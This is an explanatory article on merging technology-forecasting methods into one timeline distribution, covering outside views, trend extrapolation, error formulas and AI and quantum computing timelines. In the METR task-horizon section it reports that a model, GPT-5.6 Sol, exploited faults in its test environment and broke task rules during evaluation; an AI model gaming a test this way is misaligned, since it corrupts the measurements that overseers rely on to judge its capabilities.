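# Combining Several Forecasting Methods into One Estimate of When Something Will Happen

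## The question, the five methods and the common form of an answer

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict when a technology will appear, how well it will perform and how fast people will take it up. According to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), it became an organised discipline after the Second World War, when the United States government wanted to know which technologies would matter militarily, and companies adopted it widely in the 1960s and 1970s. Forecasters now have many methods, and two respectable ones applied to the same technology often give dates years or decades apart. To combine methods, a forecaster takes an estimate from each, merges the estimates into one set of odds over dates (a step called pooling), and then corrects those odds for whatever the methods left out.

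The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, describes a case from the 1970s. He had assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters, and Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers ran from one and a half to two and a half years, and Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, wrote about two. Minutes later, Kahneman asked Fox how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that roughly 40% of them had never finished, and that he could recall none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average.

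The book took eight years. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figure a fluke and does not count it as evidence for the method, which is fair, since one case proves little. But the same people had reached two answers that afternoon that did not overlap, and only the second allowed for the chance that the book would never be finished.

### Five ways to a date

The team extrapolated from its own rate of work, and Fox recalled how long comparable projects had taken. Both approaches have counterparts in technology forecasting, where five methods are common.

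Trend extrapolation takes a series of measurements from the case itself, such as a price, a speed or a test score, and extends it until it reaches a chosen value. It suits questions about when a capability will reach a given level. The National Research Council gives the standard warning that the method works only if the forces that drove the past trend stay in place.

Analogous trends are data series from other technologies that went through something similar. A forecaster uses them to see how such trends usually bend or stall, and relies on them most when the case's own series is short. A single past case used this way is an analogue. It can guide a forecast but doesn't provide the numbers needed to calculate odds.

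A diffusion curve tracks the share of potential users who have adopted something. The share rises slowly, then fast, then flattens at a final level called the ceiling. The curve helps estimate when something that already exists will be in common use, but not when something will be invented.

Known timelines are of two kinds: how long comparable developments took, and how long the remaining scheduled or legally fixed steps will take in the present case. The first kind shows how long such developments usually take. The second gives a date that the event is unlikely to happen before, however well the engineering goes.

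Gartner, a research and advisory company, claims that expectations of new technologies peak, collapse and then recover, a pattern it calls the hype cycle. The hype cycle is based on press coverage, investment and mood, and it doesn't produce a date. At most, it gives a forecaster reason to suspect that the opinions used in the other methods place the event too early or too late.

So two methods can give different dates without either being wrong, because the dates may be for different events. For example, an extrapolated test score may put a capability in 2029, while a diffusion curve puts its mass use in 2041. The estimates conflict only if they are for the same event.

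The National Research Council recommends using a range of methods anyway, to avoid missing relevant information. It cites the forecaster John Vanston, who advises looking at a problem from at least two of five standpoints, which include treating the future as an extension of the past and relying on expert judgment. The Council says decision makers can then have more confidence in the result. This is a weaker claim than greater accuracy, and the added confidence is useful only if the result is also accurate.

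### The inside view and the outside view

The two approaches in the textbook story are called the inside view and the outside view. Taking the inside view means predicting from the details of the case, such as the plan, the steps, the resources and the progress so far. Taking the outside view means setting those details aside, putting the case into a reference class (a set of past cases similar enough that their outcomes give odds for this one), and predicting from what happened to the class. Forecasters usually cite *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993), which argues that decision makers tend to treat their problems as unique, anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios, and neglect the statistics of the past, and so make overly optimistic forecasts. Accounts of who coined the terms differ slightly. Kahneman credits himself and Amos Tversky, while Dan Lovallo,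 interviewed for McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’*, remembers coming up with them with Kahneman in about 1993.

Kahneman meant the outside view to be the first step in a forecast. The reference class supplies a baseline, which is the prediction a forecaster would make knowing only the category a case belongs to. The forecaster then adjusts the baseline using knowledge of the particular case. For example, someone guessing the height of a woman from New York would start from the average for women in the city, then guess higher after learning that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team.

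Luke Muehlhauser's *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) keeps this order of work but uses several baselines. It deals with hard cases, where it is unclear which past cases are comparable and each side in an argument tends to end up keeping its own reference class. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had complained about such arguments, and also that a forecaster who relies on a single class gets a more specific answer than anyone's knowledge allows. In Muehlhauser's method, the forecaster takes several outside views, weights each by its relevance to the case, and combines them. If the forecaster knows something solid about how the case works, they then adjust the result with an inside view.

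Muehlhauser's example is choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city. Online reviews give one prediction of how much you will enjoy the food, a friend's opinion gives another, and your usual liking for Asian cooking gives a third. You weight them by how well each tends to predict your enjoyment and pick a Thai place. Then somebody hands you a fruit containing miraculin, which makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour. None of the three predictions reflects the fruit's effect, so you override them for that evening. Muehlhauser also proposed that people say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", because "the" hides the fact that somebody chose the reference class.

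The procedure offers a sensible order of work but little else. The post has no formula for the weights and no test on past forecasts, although Muehlhauser names people who already work this way, including Nate Silver in his election forecasts and the more successful political forecasters in Philip Tetlock's research. It also does not settle how far an inside view may move the combined estimate, which Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson have long disagreed about.

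Another of Muehlhauser's examples, the speed of a single computer processor, shows how awkward the last step can be. Speed had risen steadily for decades, through several changes in the underlying hardware, and an outside view would have been that it would go on rising. An inside view, based on physics, was that energy use per computation was not falling fast enough, so heat would halt the trend around 2005. The trend broke in 2004, but the industry's published speed projections had not been adjusted for this argument, according to a check of its roadmaps that a researcher working for Muehlhauser posted under the article. The roadmaps did contain warnings of a wall somewhere in 2003–2005, but the researcher found nobody who had predicted that the industry would hit it. The 2001 to 2005 editions still carried speed projections that proved far too high, though the editors described them as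 targets.

The example also shows that the labels are loose. Continuing a processor trend counts here as an outside view, but Kahneman classes his team's extrapolation from two chapters as an inside view. The two extrapolations differ in how much history they rest on and whether that history includes the kinds of trouble that lie ahead. The processor data covered decades and several changes of hardware, while Kahneman's team had only two chapters, written when enthusiasm was at its height and before the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems that later delayed the book.

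### Fixing the event, the threshold and the stage

The forecaster must first decide what to forecast. The National Research Council lists framing the problem as the first of three parts of a forecast, before gathering data and interpreting results. Framing a question about dates means choosing an event, a threshold and a stage. The event is what may happen, described so that a stranger could check whether it did. The threshold is the value of a measured quantity that counts as the event having happened. The stage is the point in the technology's life that the question is about: a laboratory demonstration, a first product, wide adoption or an economic effect. Kahneman's textbook shows how much the answer can depend on the stage. The team took about eight years to finish a draft, but the textbook was never used in classrooms because the ministry had lost interest by the time they delivered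 it.

Current forecasts of general artificial intelligence show the same effect. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from volunteers and publishes their combined estimate, runs two questions whose titles differ by one word. The weaker question concerns the first "weakly general" AI system. An early version of its criteria, given on the Metaculus page *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system to pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, score 90% on a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn to explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

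The stronger question omits the word "weakly". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of it, lists the criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to identify the machine, average at least 90% accuracy on a broad test of expert knowledge, score at least 90% on interview-level programming problems, and be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. For both questions, one public demonstration is enough.

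A third definition comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. It requires a system on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The event being forecast is that over half of the panel agrees such a system exists. The blogger Scott Alexander uses a fourth definition in *My AI Opinions* (2026), AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, whether or not anyone has released it.

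| Forecast | What must happen | Stage | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weaker question (October 2026) | Tests of conversation, common sense, school mathematics and a video game | Demonstration | 23 Sep 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 | 1 Nov 2029 |
| Metaculus, stronger question (October 2026) | Harder conversation test, expert knowledge, programming, assembling a model car | Demonstration | 26 Mar 2028 | 8 Nov 2030 | Oct 2036 |
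| Alexander (2026) | Able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Capability, before release | 2027 | 2034 | 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (April–May 2026) | Beats top professionals in all mainly non-physical work, at limited cost | Commercial product | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |

The 2050 in the last row is conditional on the event happening before 2100. The institute first asked experts for the probability of that, and the median answer was 80%. It then asked them for the year, assuming the event does happen before 2100, and 2050 is the answer to that second question. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047.

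The median moves by more than 22 years from the top of the table to the bottom, but definition does not account for all of the difference, because different people made the forecasts, some months apart. The two Metaculus rows are easier to compare because they come from the same site at the same time, with about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters. There, the stricter criteria add three years and two months. The gap is larger within the expert panel. In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, and the median expert gave even odds for 2030 or earlier. The panel's median date for AI outperforming professionals across the economy, given in the same weeks, was twenty years later.

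The definitions also cannot be ranked from least to most demanding, with each including the requirements of the one before. A system with no robotic skill could satisfy the institute's panel but fail Metaculus's stronger question because it could not assemble a model car. If a forecaster averaged 2030 and 2050, the result would not be an estimate for any of the defined events.

Forecasts for the same question also change over time. The median for the stronger question was April 2030 in February 2025 (Metaculus, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, 2020), June 2033 that October (on the page for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, 2020), and November 2030 a year later. These changes are about as large as the gap between the two questions, which is a reason to record the date of each forecast.

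Unusually, Alexander forecasts two stages separately. He defines a "diffusion gap", the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the time when AI actually does half of them, and gives it a 50% chance of being shorter than ten years and a 25% chance of being shorter than three. He starts from the personal computer, which by his account took about 20 years to make a similar transition, and shortens that estimate because AI has so far spread faster. His median for the capability is 2034, so his central guess for when AI actually does half of these jobs is about a decade later, in the 2040s.

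### A probability for every date

Estimates from different methods can only be merged if they have the same form. The form that works is a timeline estimate, which is a probability distribution over the date of a defined event, including the chance that it never happens. It is easiest to handle as a cumulative curve, which gives the probability F(*t*) that the event has happened by date *t*. The curve never falls, and it levels off at one minus the probability that the event never happens.

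Fox's recollections give such a curve. It is zero for seven years, rises to 60% by year ten, and stays there permanently. If finishing times are spread evenly between seven and ten years, it passes 50% after nine and a half. If Fox had put the failures at 55%, the curve would have stopped at 45% and there would have been no median date to report, which is one reason not to require a single year from a method.

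In practice "never" usually means "not before some distant cut-off". Metaculus's stronger question runs to the end of 2199, and in February 2025 Metaculus showed 1.7% of the probability beyond that. The expert panel's cut-off is 2100, with 20% beyond it. To put the panel's answer into the common form, one multiplies the conditional figures by 0.8: the 25% by 2039 becomes 20%, the 50% by 2050 becomes 40%, and the 75% by 2065 becomes 60%. The unconditional curve therefore reaches 50% in about 2057 or 2058, seven or eight years later than the figure that a headline would carry. (The result is approximate, since multiplying the medians of two sets of answers does not give exactly the median of the products.)

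Other conditions need the same care. If one method assumes that no government bans the technology and another does not, their curves cover different sets of possible futures. Before merging the curves, the forecaster has to state the condition and estimate its probability.

Probability before today's date also needs checking. In the table, a quarter of the probability for Metaculus's weaker question falls before 23 September 2026, although the question was still open in October. Some of that may come from forecasts that nobody has updated. But a forecaster can also coherently believe that the event has already happened, because the criteria date the event to the first public description of a qualifying system, even if judges only later find that it qualifies.

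Most forecasts arrive as a median and a range, and turning them into a curve takes one assumption about shape. Suppose that in 2026 a forecaster gives a median of 2034 and an 80% interval from 2030 to 2042. That fixes three points: 10% by 2030, 50% by 2034 and 90% by 2042. In waiting times these are 4, 8 and 16 years, each double the one before, so a bell curve drawn on the logarithm of the waiting time (a lognormal distribution) passes through all three. Its spread is

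σ = ln(16/8) / 1.2816 ≈ 0.54,

where 1.2816 is the number of standard deviations between the median of a bell curve and its 90% point. The probability for any other date then follows from

F(*t*) = Φ( ln(*t*/8) / 0.54 ),

where *t* is the number of years from 2026 and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 19% by 2031, 66% by 2036 and 95% by 2046. Straight lines between the three points would give 20% by 2031 but only 60% by 2036, and nothing at all beyond 2042. The choice of shape matters little near the stated points and a good deal in the tails. If the forecaster also thinks that there is a 10% chance of "never", and meant the interval to apply only if the event happens, every value shrinks by a tenth and the median slips by seven or eight months.

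Some methods supply a yearly chance instead of a date. If technologies in a reference class spent 60 years between them at the present stage, and three of them moved on in that time, the chance is about 5% a year. This is a hazard rate: the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. With a constant rate *h*, the probability of no event in *n* years is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so

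F(*n*) = 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

At a constant rate of 5% a year, the probability that the event has happened is 40% after ten years and 64% after twenty, and it passes 50% in the fourteenth year. The rate can also change over time. For example, three years at 2% followed by two at 10% give 1 − 0.98³ × 0.90² ≈ 24%. A constant rate implies that the event will eventually happen, so to allow for a chance of "never", the forecaster multiplies the whole curve by the probability that the event is possible at all.

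Forecasters can also convert a curve back into yearly chances, which is a useful check. The probability the curve adds in a year, divided by the probability still outstanding at the start of that year, is the chance that the event happens that year if it hasn't happened already. The lognormal curve above implies almost no chance in the first year, 10% in the fifth and 17% in the ninth, and the forecaster can ask whether anything about the technology justifies that rise. For general AI, the same calculation gives about 14% a year for Metaculus's stronger question between early 2028 and late 2030. For the expert panel, after the correction for "never", it gives less than 2% a year until 2039 and about 2.6% a year from then until 2050.

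## Extrapolating a trend, and correcting it with analogous trends

Trend extrapolation requires the least outside information of the five methods. Calculating a date takes a minute, and most of the remaining work is finding out how wrong that date could be.

### The crossing date

The forecaster starts by choosing a measure so closely tied to the event that reaching the threshold would settle the question, or nearly. They plot its past values on a logarithmic scale, where steady percentage growth makes a straight line, and take the slope of the line as the growth rate. The date at which the line reaches the threshold follows from

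*t* = ln(threshold / current value) / growth rate,

where *t* is in years and the growth rate is the yearly change in the logarithm. For example, solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, put the average fall since 1980 at about 10% a year. A forecaster who wanted to know in 2013 when the price would halve would have got ln(0.5) / (−0.10) ≈ 6.9 years, or 2020.

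The formula assumes a trend. Over the same period, nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times more expensive, while coal, after inflation, costs about what it did in 1890. The formula also doesn't specify where the line should start. Many forecasters extend the fitted line, even when the latest value is well above or below it. Farmer and Lafond start from the latest value and add the average yearly change, which gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially a few years ahead.

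More elaborate curves exist, but the case for them is weak so far. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) screened 5,498 articles and found 25 relevant studies of trend extrapolation. Growth curves and standard time-series methods remained popular, and the evidence did not yet show that newer hybrids with machine learning do better.

### How far off the date can be

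A crossing date can be wrong because the forecaster has misjudged the growth rate, because random shocks push the series off course, or because the threshold is in the wrong place. Farmer and Lafond's paper deals with the rate and the shocks. It treats the logarithm of a cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *e*(*t*).

Each year the value changes by the drift *μ*, the technology's long-run rate, plus a random shock *e* with standard deviation *K*, the technology's volatility. The value does not tend to return to its earlier trend line, so shocks accumulate, and a bad year leaves the series permanently higher than it would have been.

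If a forecaster estimates *μ* from *m* yearly changes and forecasts *n* years ahead, the variance of the error is roughly

*K*² × (*n* + *n*²/*m*).

The *n* inside the brackets comes from the accumulating shocks, and it would remain even if the forecaster knew the rate exactly. The *n*²/*m* comes from the error in the estimated rate, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. (Because *K* is also an estimate, the expected squared error is larger by a further factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which is 2 with five changes and close to 1 with thirty.) At twenty years, the bracket is 100 with five yearly changes, of which 80 comes from uncertainty about the rate, and 32 with 33 changes.

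Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data available at a past date and comparing the forecast with what followed. They used the costs of 53 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and household appliances. Using only the six most recent yearly values each time, they made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This seems to be because shocks come in runs, with one bad year tending to follow another. After they corrected for this, which widens the spread by a factor of about 1.4, the whole distribution of errors matched the theory well. At long horizons, progress was also slightly slower than forecast, though there were few data to judge by.

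The test makes the method look better than it is because it excluded 13 of the original 66 technologies, those whose costs showed no statistically significant fall over the full record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to exclude. For a technology that has improved for only a few years, the chance of disappointment is therefore probably higher than the formula gives.

The formula turns a crossing date into a timeline estimate. The probability that the measure is past the threshold after *n* years is

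F(*n*) = Φ( (*rn* − *d*) / *S*(*n*) ),

where *r* is the yearly rate of improvement, *d* is the distance to the threshold in logarithms, and *S*(*n*) is the spread of the error after *n* years. For solar modules Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes, a rate of 0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. With their correction for runs of shocks, the question about a halved price gets these answers:

| Year | 2016 | 2018 | 2020 | 2023 | 2028 | 2033 |
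|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that a module costs $0.41 or less (2013 dollars) | 13% | 34% | 50% | 66% | 80% | 87% |

The median is the date from the simple formula. The curve rises from 13% to 50% in four years but takes thirteen more to reach 87%, because the price can reach the threshold later than the median date by more than it can reach it earlier. Strictly, the curve gives the probability that the price is below the threshold in a given year. The probability that the price has been below it at some point by then is a little higher, since a price can dip below the threshold and rise again.

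The same curve also gives the probability that the event never happens. At long horizons, only uncertainty about the rate matters, so F levels off at the probability that the technology is really improving, and the remainder is the chance of "never". The probability of real improvement is over 99% with 33 years of solar data, but would be roughly 85% with only five years of data at the same rate and volatility.

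Uncertainty about the threshold has to be handled separately. Doubling the threshold delays the crossing by ln 2 divided by the growth rate, which is seven years for a trend that grows 10% a year but only three months for one that doubles every three months. The exact threshold therefore matters much more for slow trends than for fast ones. A forecaster who is unsure of the threshold can draw a curve for each plausible value, then take a weighted average of the probabilities at each date.

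### Time or production

Costs may fall because time passes, or because people make more of the product and learn from it. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage with every doubling of cumulative production.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared six such laws on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of cost and production figures. They fitted every law to the early years and scored its forecasts of the later ones. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's close behind. A law based on annual production alone did worse over short horizons, and one that combined annual and cumulative production did worse over long ones. The law that combined time with cumulative production fitted the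 past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison, which is a reason not to add terms to a curve just because they improve the fit.

Moore's and Wright's laws were about equally accurate because production had grown exponentially in nearly every case, and the two laws predict the same trend when that happens. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. It also found that when one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off in the same direction, so agreement between them adds little confidence.

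In Nagy and colleagues' data, forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Using data to 2009, they projected that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way, and 2 cents in 2030, with an expected error of a factor of about five.

Moore's law is more practical for forecasting a date, because Wright's law gives only the amount of production at which the cost reaches the threshold, so the forecaster must forecast production as well. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of space launch costs, shows how much the result depends on that second forecast. Its central projection takes the cost of lifting a kilogram to orbit from about $3,800 today to $1,600 at the end of the decade and $300 in 2040, assuming that the mass launched keeps growing by 13.3% a year, the average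 for 2010 to 2025. The study starts at 2010 because a statistical test found that costs began to fall faster with experience around then, and it includes alternative projections using growth rates from the past 10 and 30 years. Wright's law is most useful where production could break from its past growth, for instance because a government has committed to a building programme.

### METR's task-length trend

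METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, tracks probably the most cited trend in AI forecasting. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the original paper, found that the horizon of the leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024.

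Suppose that the event is a 50% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The dates below assume that the leading system had a horizon of 16 hours in early May 2026, so reaching 167 hours takes log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives three doubling times, depending on how far back the fit goes.

| Data used for the rate | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time from 16 to 167 hours | Crossing date |
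|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 1.8 years | March 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 1.2 years | July 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 0.8 years | March 2027 |

Where the fit starts affects the middle date more here than the statistical error within a fit does. METR's 95% interval for the rate since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which would move the middle date by only three or four months either way. Hindcasting favours long windows, since Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors kept shrinking as they used more years of data, up to the 16 they could test properly. But their data were product costs, and a long window is the wrong choice if the rate has really changed.

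There is some evidence that the trend has sped up. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data at the AI company Anthropic and concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, and the finding covers only tasks that are easy to measure. Anthropic's test scores began rising faster around October 2025, so METR's January doubling times are based on hardly any data from after the change. However, the published version leaves out much of the evidence on what caused the change, and faster progress at one company may not extend to the whole field. A reasonable forecaster would give some weight to all three rates, and perhaps to a faster one.

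The measurements have also become less reliable. METR's January suite had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Changing the suite alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. That interval is about two doublings wide, so uncertainty about the starting point alone could shift a crossing date by several months.

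METR has warned since 8 May 2026 on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The 16-hour figure is therefore as much the limit of reliable measurement as a measurement itself, and the leading system may already have exceeded it. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, the model exploited faults in the test environment or broke the rules of the task more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, and its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

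In November 2026, METR published a new version of its time horizon chart in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, says the new version uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Newsroom America gives four months as the doubling time on the earlier chart. At that pace, 3.4 doublings take a little over a year, close to the middle row of the table.

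All this concerns the horizon on METR's tasks, but someone who asks about month-long tasks usually means real work. METR notes that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that its human times are those of a capable newcomer without background knowledge. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from usage data released by OpenAI and Google that AI handles far shorter tasks inside those companies than METR's chart suggests. He writes that the horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict.

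Four months of data from one company aren't enough to establish the growth rate. But the size of the gap matters even if both horizons grow equally fast. If the horizon on real work is a tenth of the measured one, reaching any given length takes another 3.3 doublings, which roughly doubles every waiting time in the table. If it also grows more slowly, METR's trend gives little more than a lower bound on the wait for real work.

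### A quantum forecast from 2020

Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, had a harder measurement problem because the quantity they wanted to extrapolate hardly existed yet. A quantum computer stores information in physical qubits, which make errors. An error-correcting code combines many of them into one reliable logical qubit. Breaking RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, would take about 4,100 logical qubits, and in 2020 nobody had built even one.

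So they constructed an index, the generalized logical qubit, from two quantities that laboratories do report: the number of physical qubits, and the error rate of operations on pairs of qubits. The index multiplies the number of physical qubits by the factor

[ 4 × log(√10 *p* / 10⁻¹⁸) / log(10⁻² / *p*) + 1 ]⁻²,

where *p* is the error rate, 10⁻² is roughly the rate below which error correction starts to work, and 10⁻¹⁸ is the error rate they require of a logical qubit. At an error rate of 0.1% the factor is 1/3,969, so one logical qubit takes about 4,000 physical ones and breaking RSA-2048 takes about 16 million. At 0.5% a single logical qubit takes about 47,000.

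They then fitted separate exponential trends to the record qubit counts and record error rates of superconducting machines from 2007 to 2020, and combined the two. To see how much the fit depended on particular machines, they randomly resampled the data 1,000 times and refitted the trends each time. The model predicted the first generalized logical qubit in early 2030, with a 90% interval from early 2026 to early 2033, and the breaking of RSA-2048 in early 2050, with an interval from mid-2039 to mid-2058. (The paper's abstract and results give 2026 as the start of the first interval, but its conclusion gives 2024.) They regarded this as an optimistic limit on progress, because they used only record values, ignored the trade-off between the number of qubits and their accuracy, and assumed that error rates would keep falling exponentially. The experts in a 2019 survey were even more optimistic.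 Half of them thought it likely or highly likely that a quantum computer could break RSA-2048 by 2035.

The intervals seem narrow given how little data supports them. In a typical redraw, the trend in qubit counts rested on 11 record values and the trend in error rates on six. The model also treats noise as a temporary departure from a fixed line. A random-walk model, in which shocks accumulate, would probably have given a wider range. Sevilla and Riedel found that 9 of 10 later records fell inside the 90% intervals, but they only tested forecasts up to four years ahead. When they fitted only the data from 2014 on, the optimistic end of the forecast came much earlier.

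Whether later hardware has proved the forecast wrong depends heavily on the threshold. In December 2024 Google announced Willow, a superconducting chip with 105 qubits on which a larger error-correcting code made fewer errors than a smaller one, as fault-tolerant computing requires. If that counts as proof of concept, the model had given it less than a 5% chance of arriving so soon. But the forecast used an index of generalized logical qubits, and Willow's error rate of about 0.3% for two-qubit operations gives it less than a hundredth of one. That is more than a hundred times short of the threshold, so by this measure the forecast had not failed. The threshold for breaking RSA-2048 has also changed, since Craig Gidney estimated in 2025 that fewer than a million noisy qubits would be enough.

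### Borrowing a rate and a volatility

Sevilla and Riedel had enough data to fit a line. Analogous trends help most when a technology has only three or four data points, which give almost no information about its volatility and not much about its rate.

Volatility is the easier of the two to borrow. Across Farmer and Lafond's 53 improving technologies, the faster the improvement, the larger the yearly shocks. Their fitted line is

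*K* ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × (yearly rate of improvement),

and it accounts for 87% of the variation between technologies. A technology that improves by 20% a year would thus have a volatility of about 0.17. The examples run from aluminium, with a rate of 2% and a volatility of 0.04, through transistors, at 50% and 0.24, to DNA sequencing, at 84% and 0.83 (all rates are yearly changes in the logarithm). A forecaster can put the borrowed *K* straight into the error formula.

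For the rate, the usual answer is to average the case's own rate with the average of a group of comparable technologies. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls an extreme estimate towards the middle:

combined rate = *w* × own rate + (1 − *w*) × group average,

*w* = *B*² / (*B*² + *K*²/*m*).

Here *B* is the spread of true rates within the group, and *K*²/*m* is the variance of the case's own estimated rate. When the group's members differ widely, or the case has a long record, *w* approaches 1 and the estimate depends mostly on the case's own data. If the members are similar and the record is short, the group's data have more influence.

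In an invented example, an energy technology's cost has fallen by 20% a year over four yearly changes, with solar's volatility of 0.15. The standard error of its rate is 0.15/√4, or 7.5 percentage points. Farmer and Lafond list ten energy technologies, including the ones that did not improve, and their average fall is about 2% a year with a spread of roughly 6 points. Part of that spread is noise in the ten estimates, which a careful forecaster would subtract first. Using the 6-point spread, the weight on the technology's own trend, *w*, is about 0.4, and the combined rate is a little over 9% a year. A tenfold fall in cost would take about 25 years at the combined rate, compared with 11 or 12 years on the technology's own trend. After ten years at the same pace, *w* would rise to 0.63 and the combined rate to more than 13%.

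Shrinkage also narrows the forecast. If the forecaster knows the group average well, the rate's part of the error formula falls from *n*²/*m* to *w* × *n*²/*m*. But shrinkage assumes that the case belongs with the group. If nothing like the case has happened before, shrinkage moves a correct estimate towards an irrelevant average.

### Choosing the analogues

The ten energy technologies also show how easily a forecaster can choose the wrong comparison group. Four of them (geothermal power, wind and two kinds of solar) had clearly falling costs, with an average decline of 6.5% a year. Someone who already thinks of the new technology as a success will naturally compare it with these four. The average decline for all ten, which include nuclear power, gas plants, pipelines and fuels, was 2% a year. If the new technology has no cost record of its own, using the four instead of the ten shortens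 the estimated time for its cost to halve from 35 years to 11.

Using only the four successes distorts the weighting as well as the average. They are much more alike than the ten, so *B* comes out smaller and the group gets more weight. In the example above, *w* falls from 0.4 to about 0.1. A group chosen after seeing the answers therefore gives the wrong rate and makes the forecaster surer of it. The remedy is to write down a rule for membership before looking at any rates, such as "every energy technology in this database with at least ten years of costs", and to keep the failures in. Repeating the calculation with a second defensible rule shows how much the date depends on the choice of rule.

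Forecasters can't average analogues that are stories rather than data series, and they tend to use whichever case comes to mind first. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested a remedy in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2007). Experts listed as many similar past cases as they could, rated how similar each was to the present one, and noted the outcome each implied. An administrator, not the expert, then used a fixed rule to derive the forecast from these answers. The experts were predicting the decisions people made in eight real conflicts. They were right 32% of the time without the procedure, little better than guessing, and 46% of the time with it. Accuracy was 60% among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

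The experiment tested forecasts of which of several outcomes would occur, not when, so it gives no error rate for dates. But it separated recalling cases from drawing the conclusion, which leaves one less chance to steer the answer. It also suggests a modest test for any analogy in a technology forecast, which is to ask whether the person offering it knows the earlier case at first hand and can name another.

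### Sudden jumps

Past trends can also show how often a trend suddenly jumps upwards. Sevilla and Riedel cite a study by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, who looked for such jumps in 37 technological trends. She found a robust one in 32% of the trends, and put the chance at about 0.1% per trend per year. The first figure is much higher because the trends cover long periods. At 0.1% a year, a trend needs nearly 400 years to reach a 32% chance of a jump. Over a 20-year forecast, the chance is only 2%.

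That 2% is separate from the model's own error. Sevilla and Riedel say that their intervals leave it out, so a reader might add up to two percentage points to their 5% probability that a quantum computer breaks RSA-2048 before 2039. Adding the full two points assumes that any jump would be large enough to cross the whole remaining distance, which is generous.

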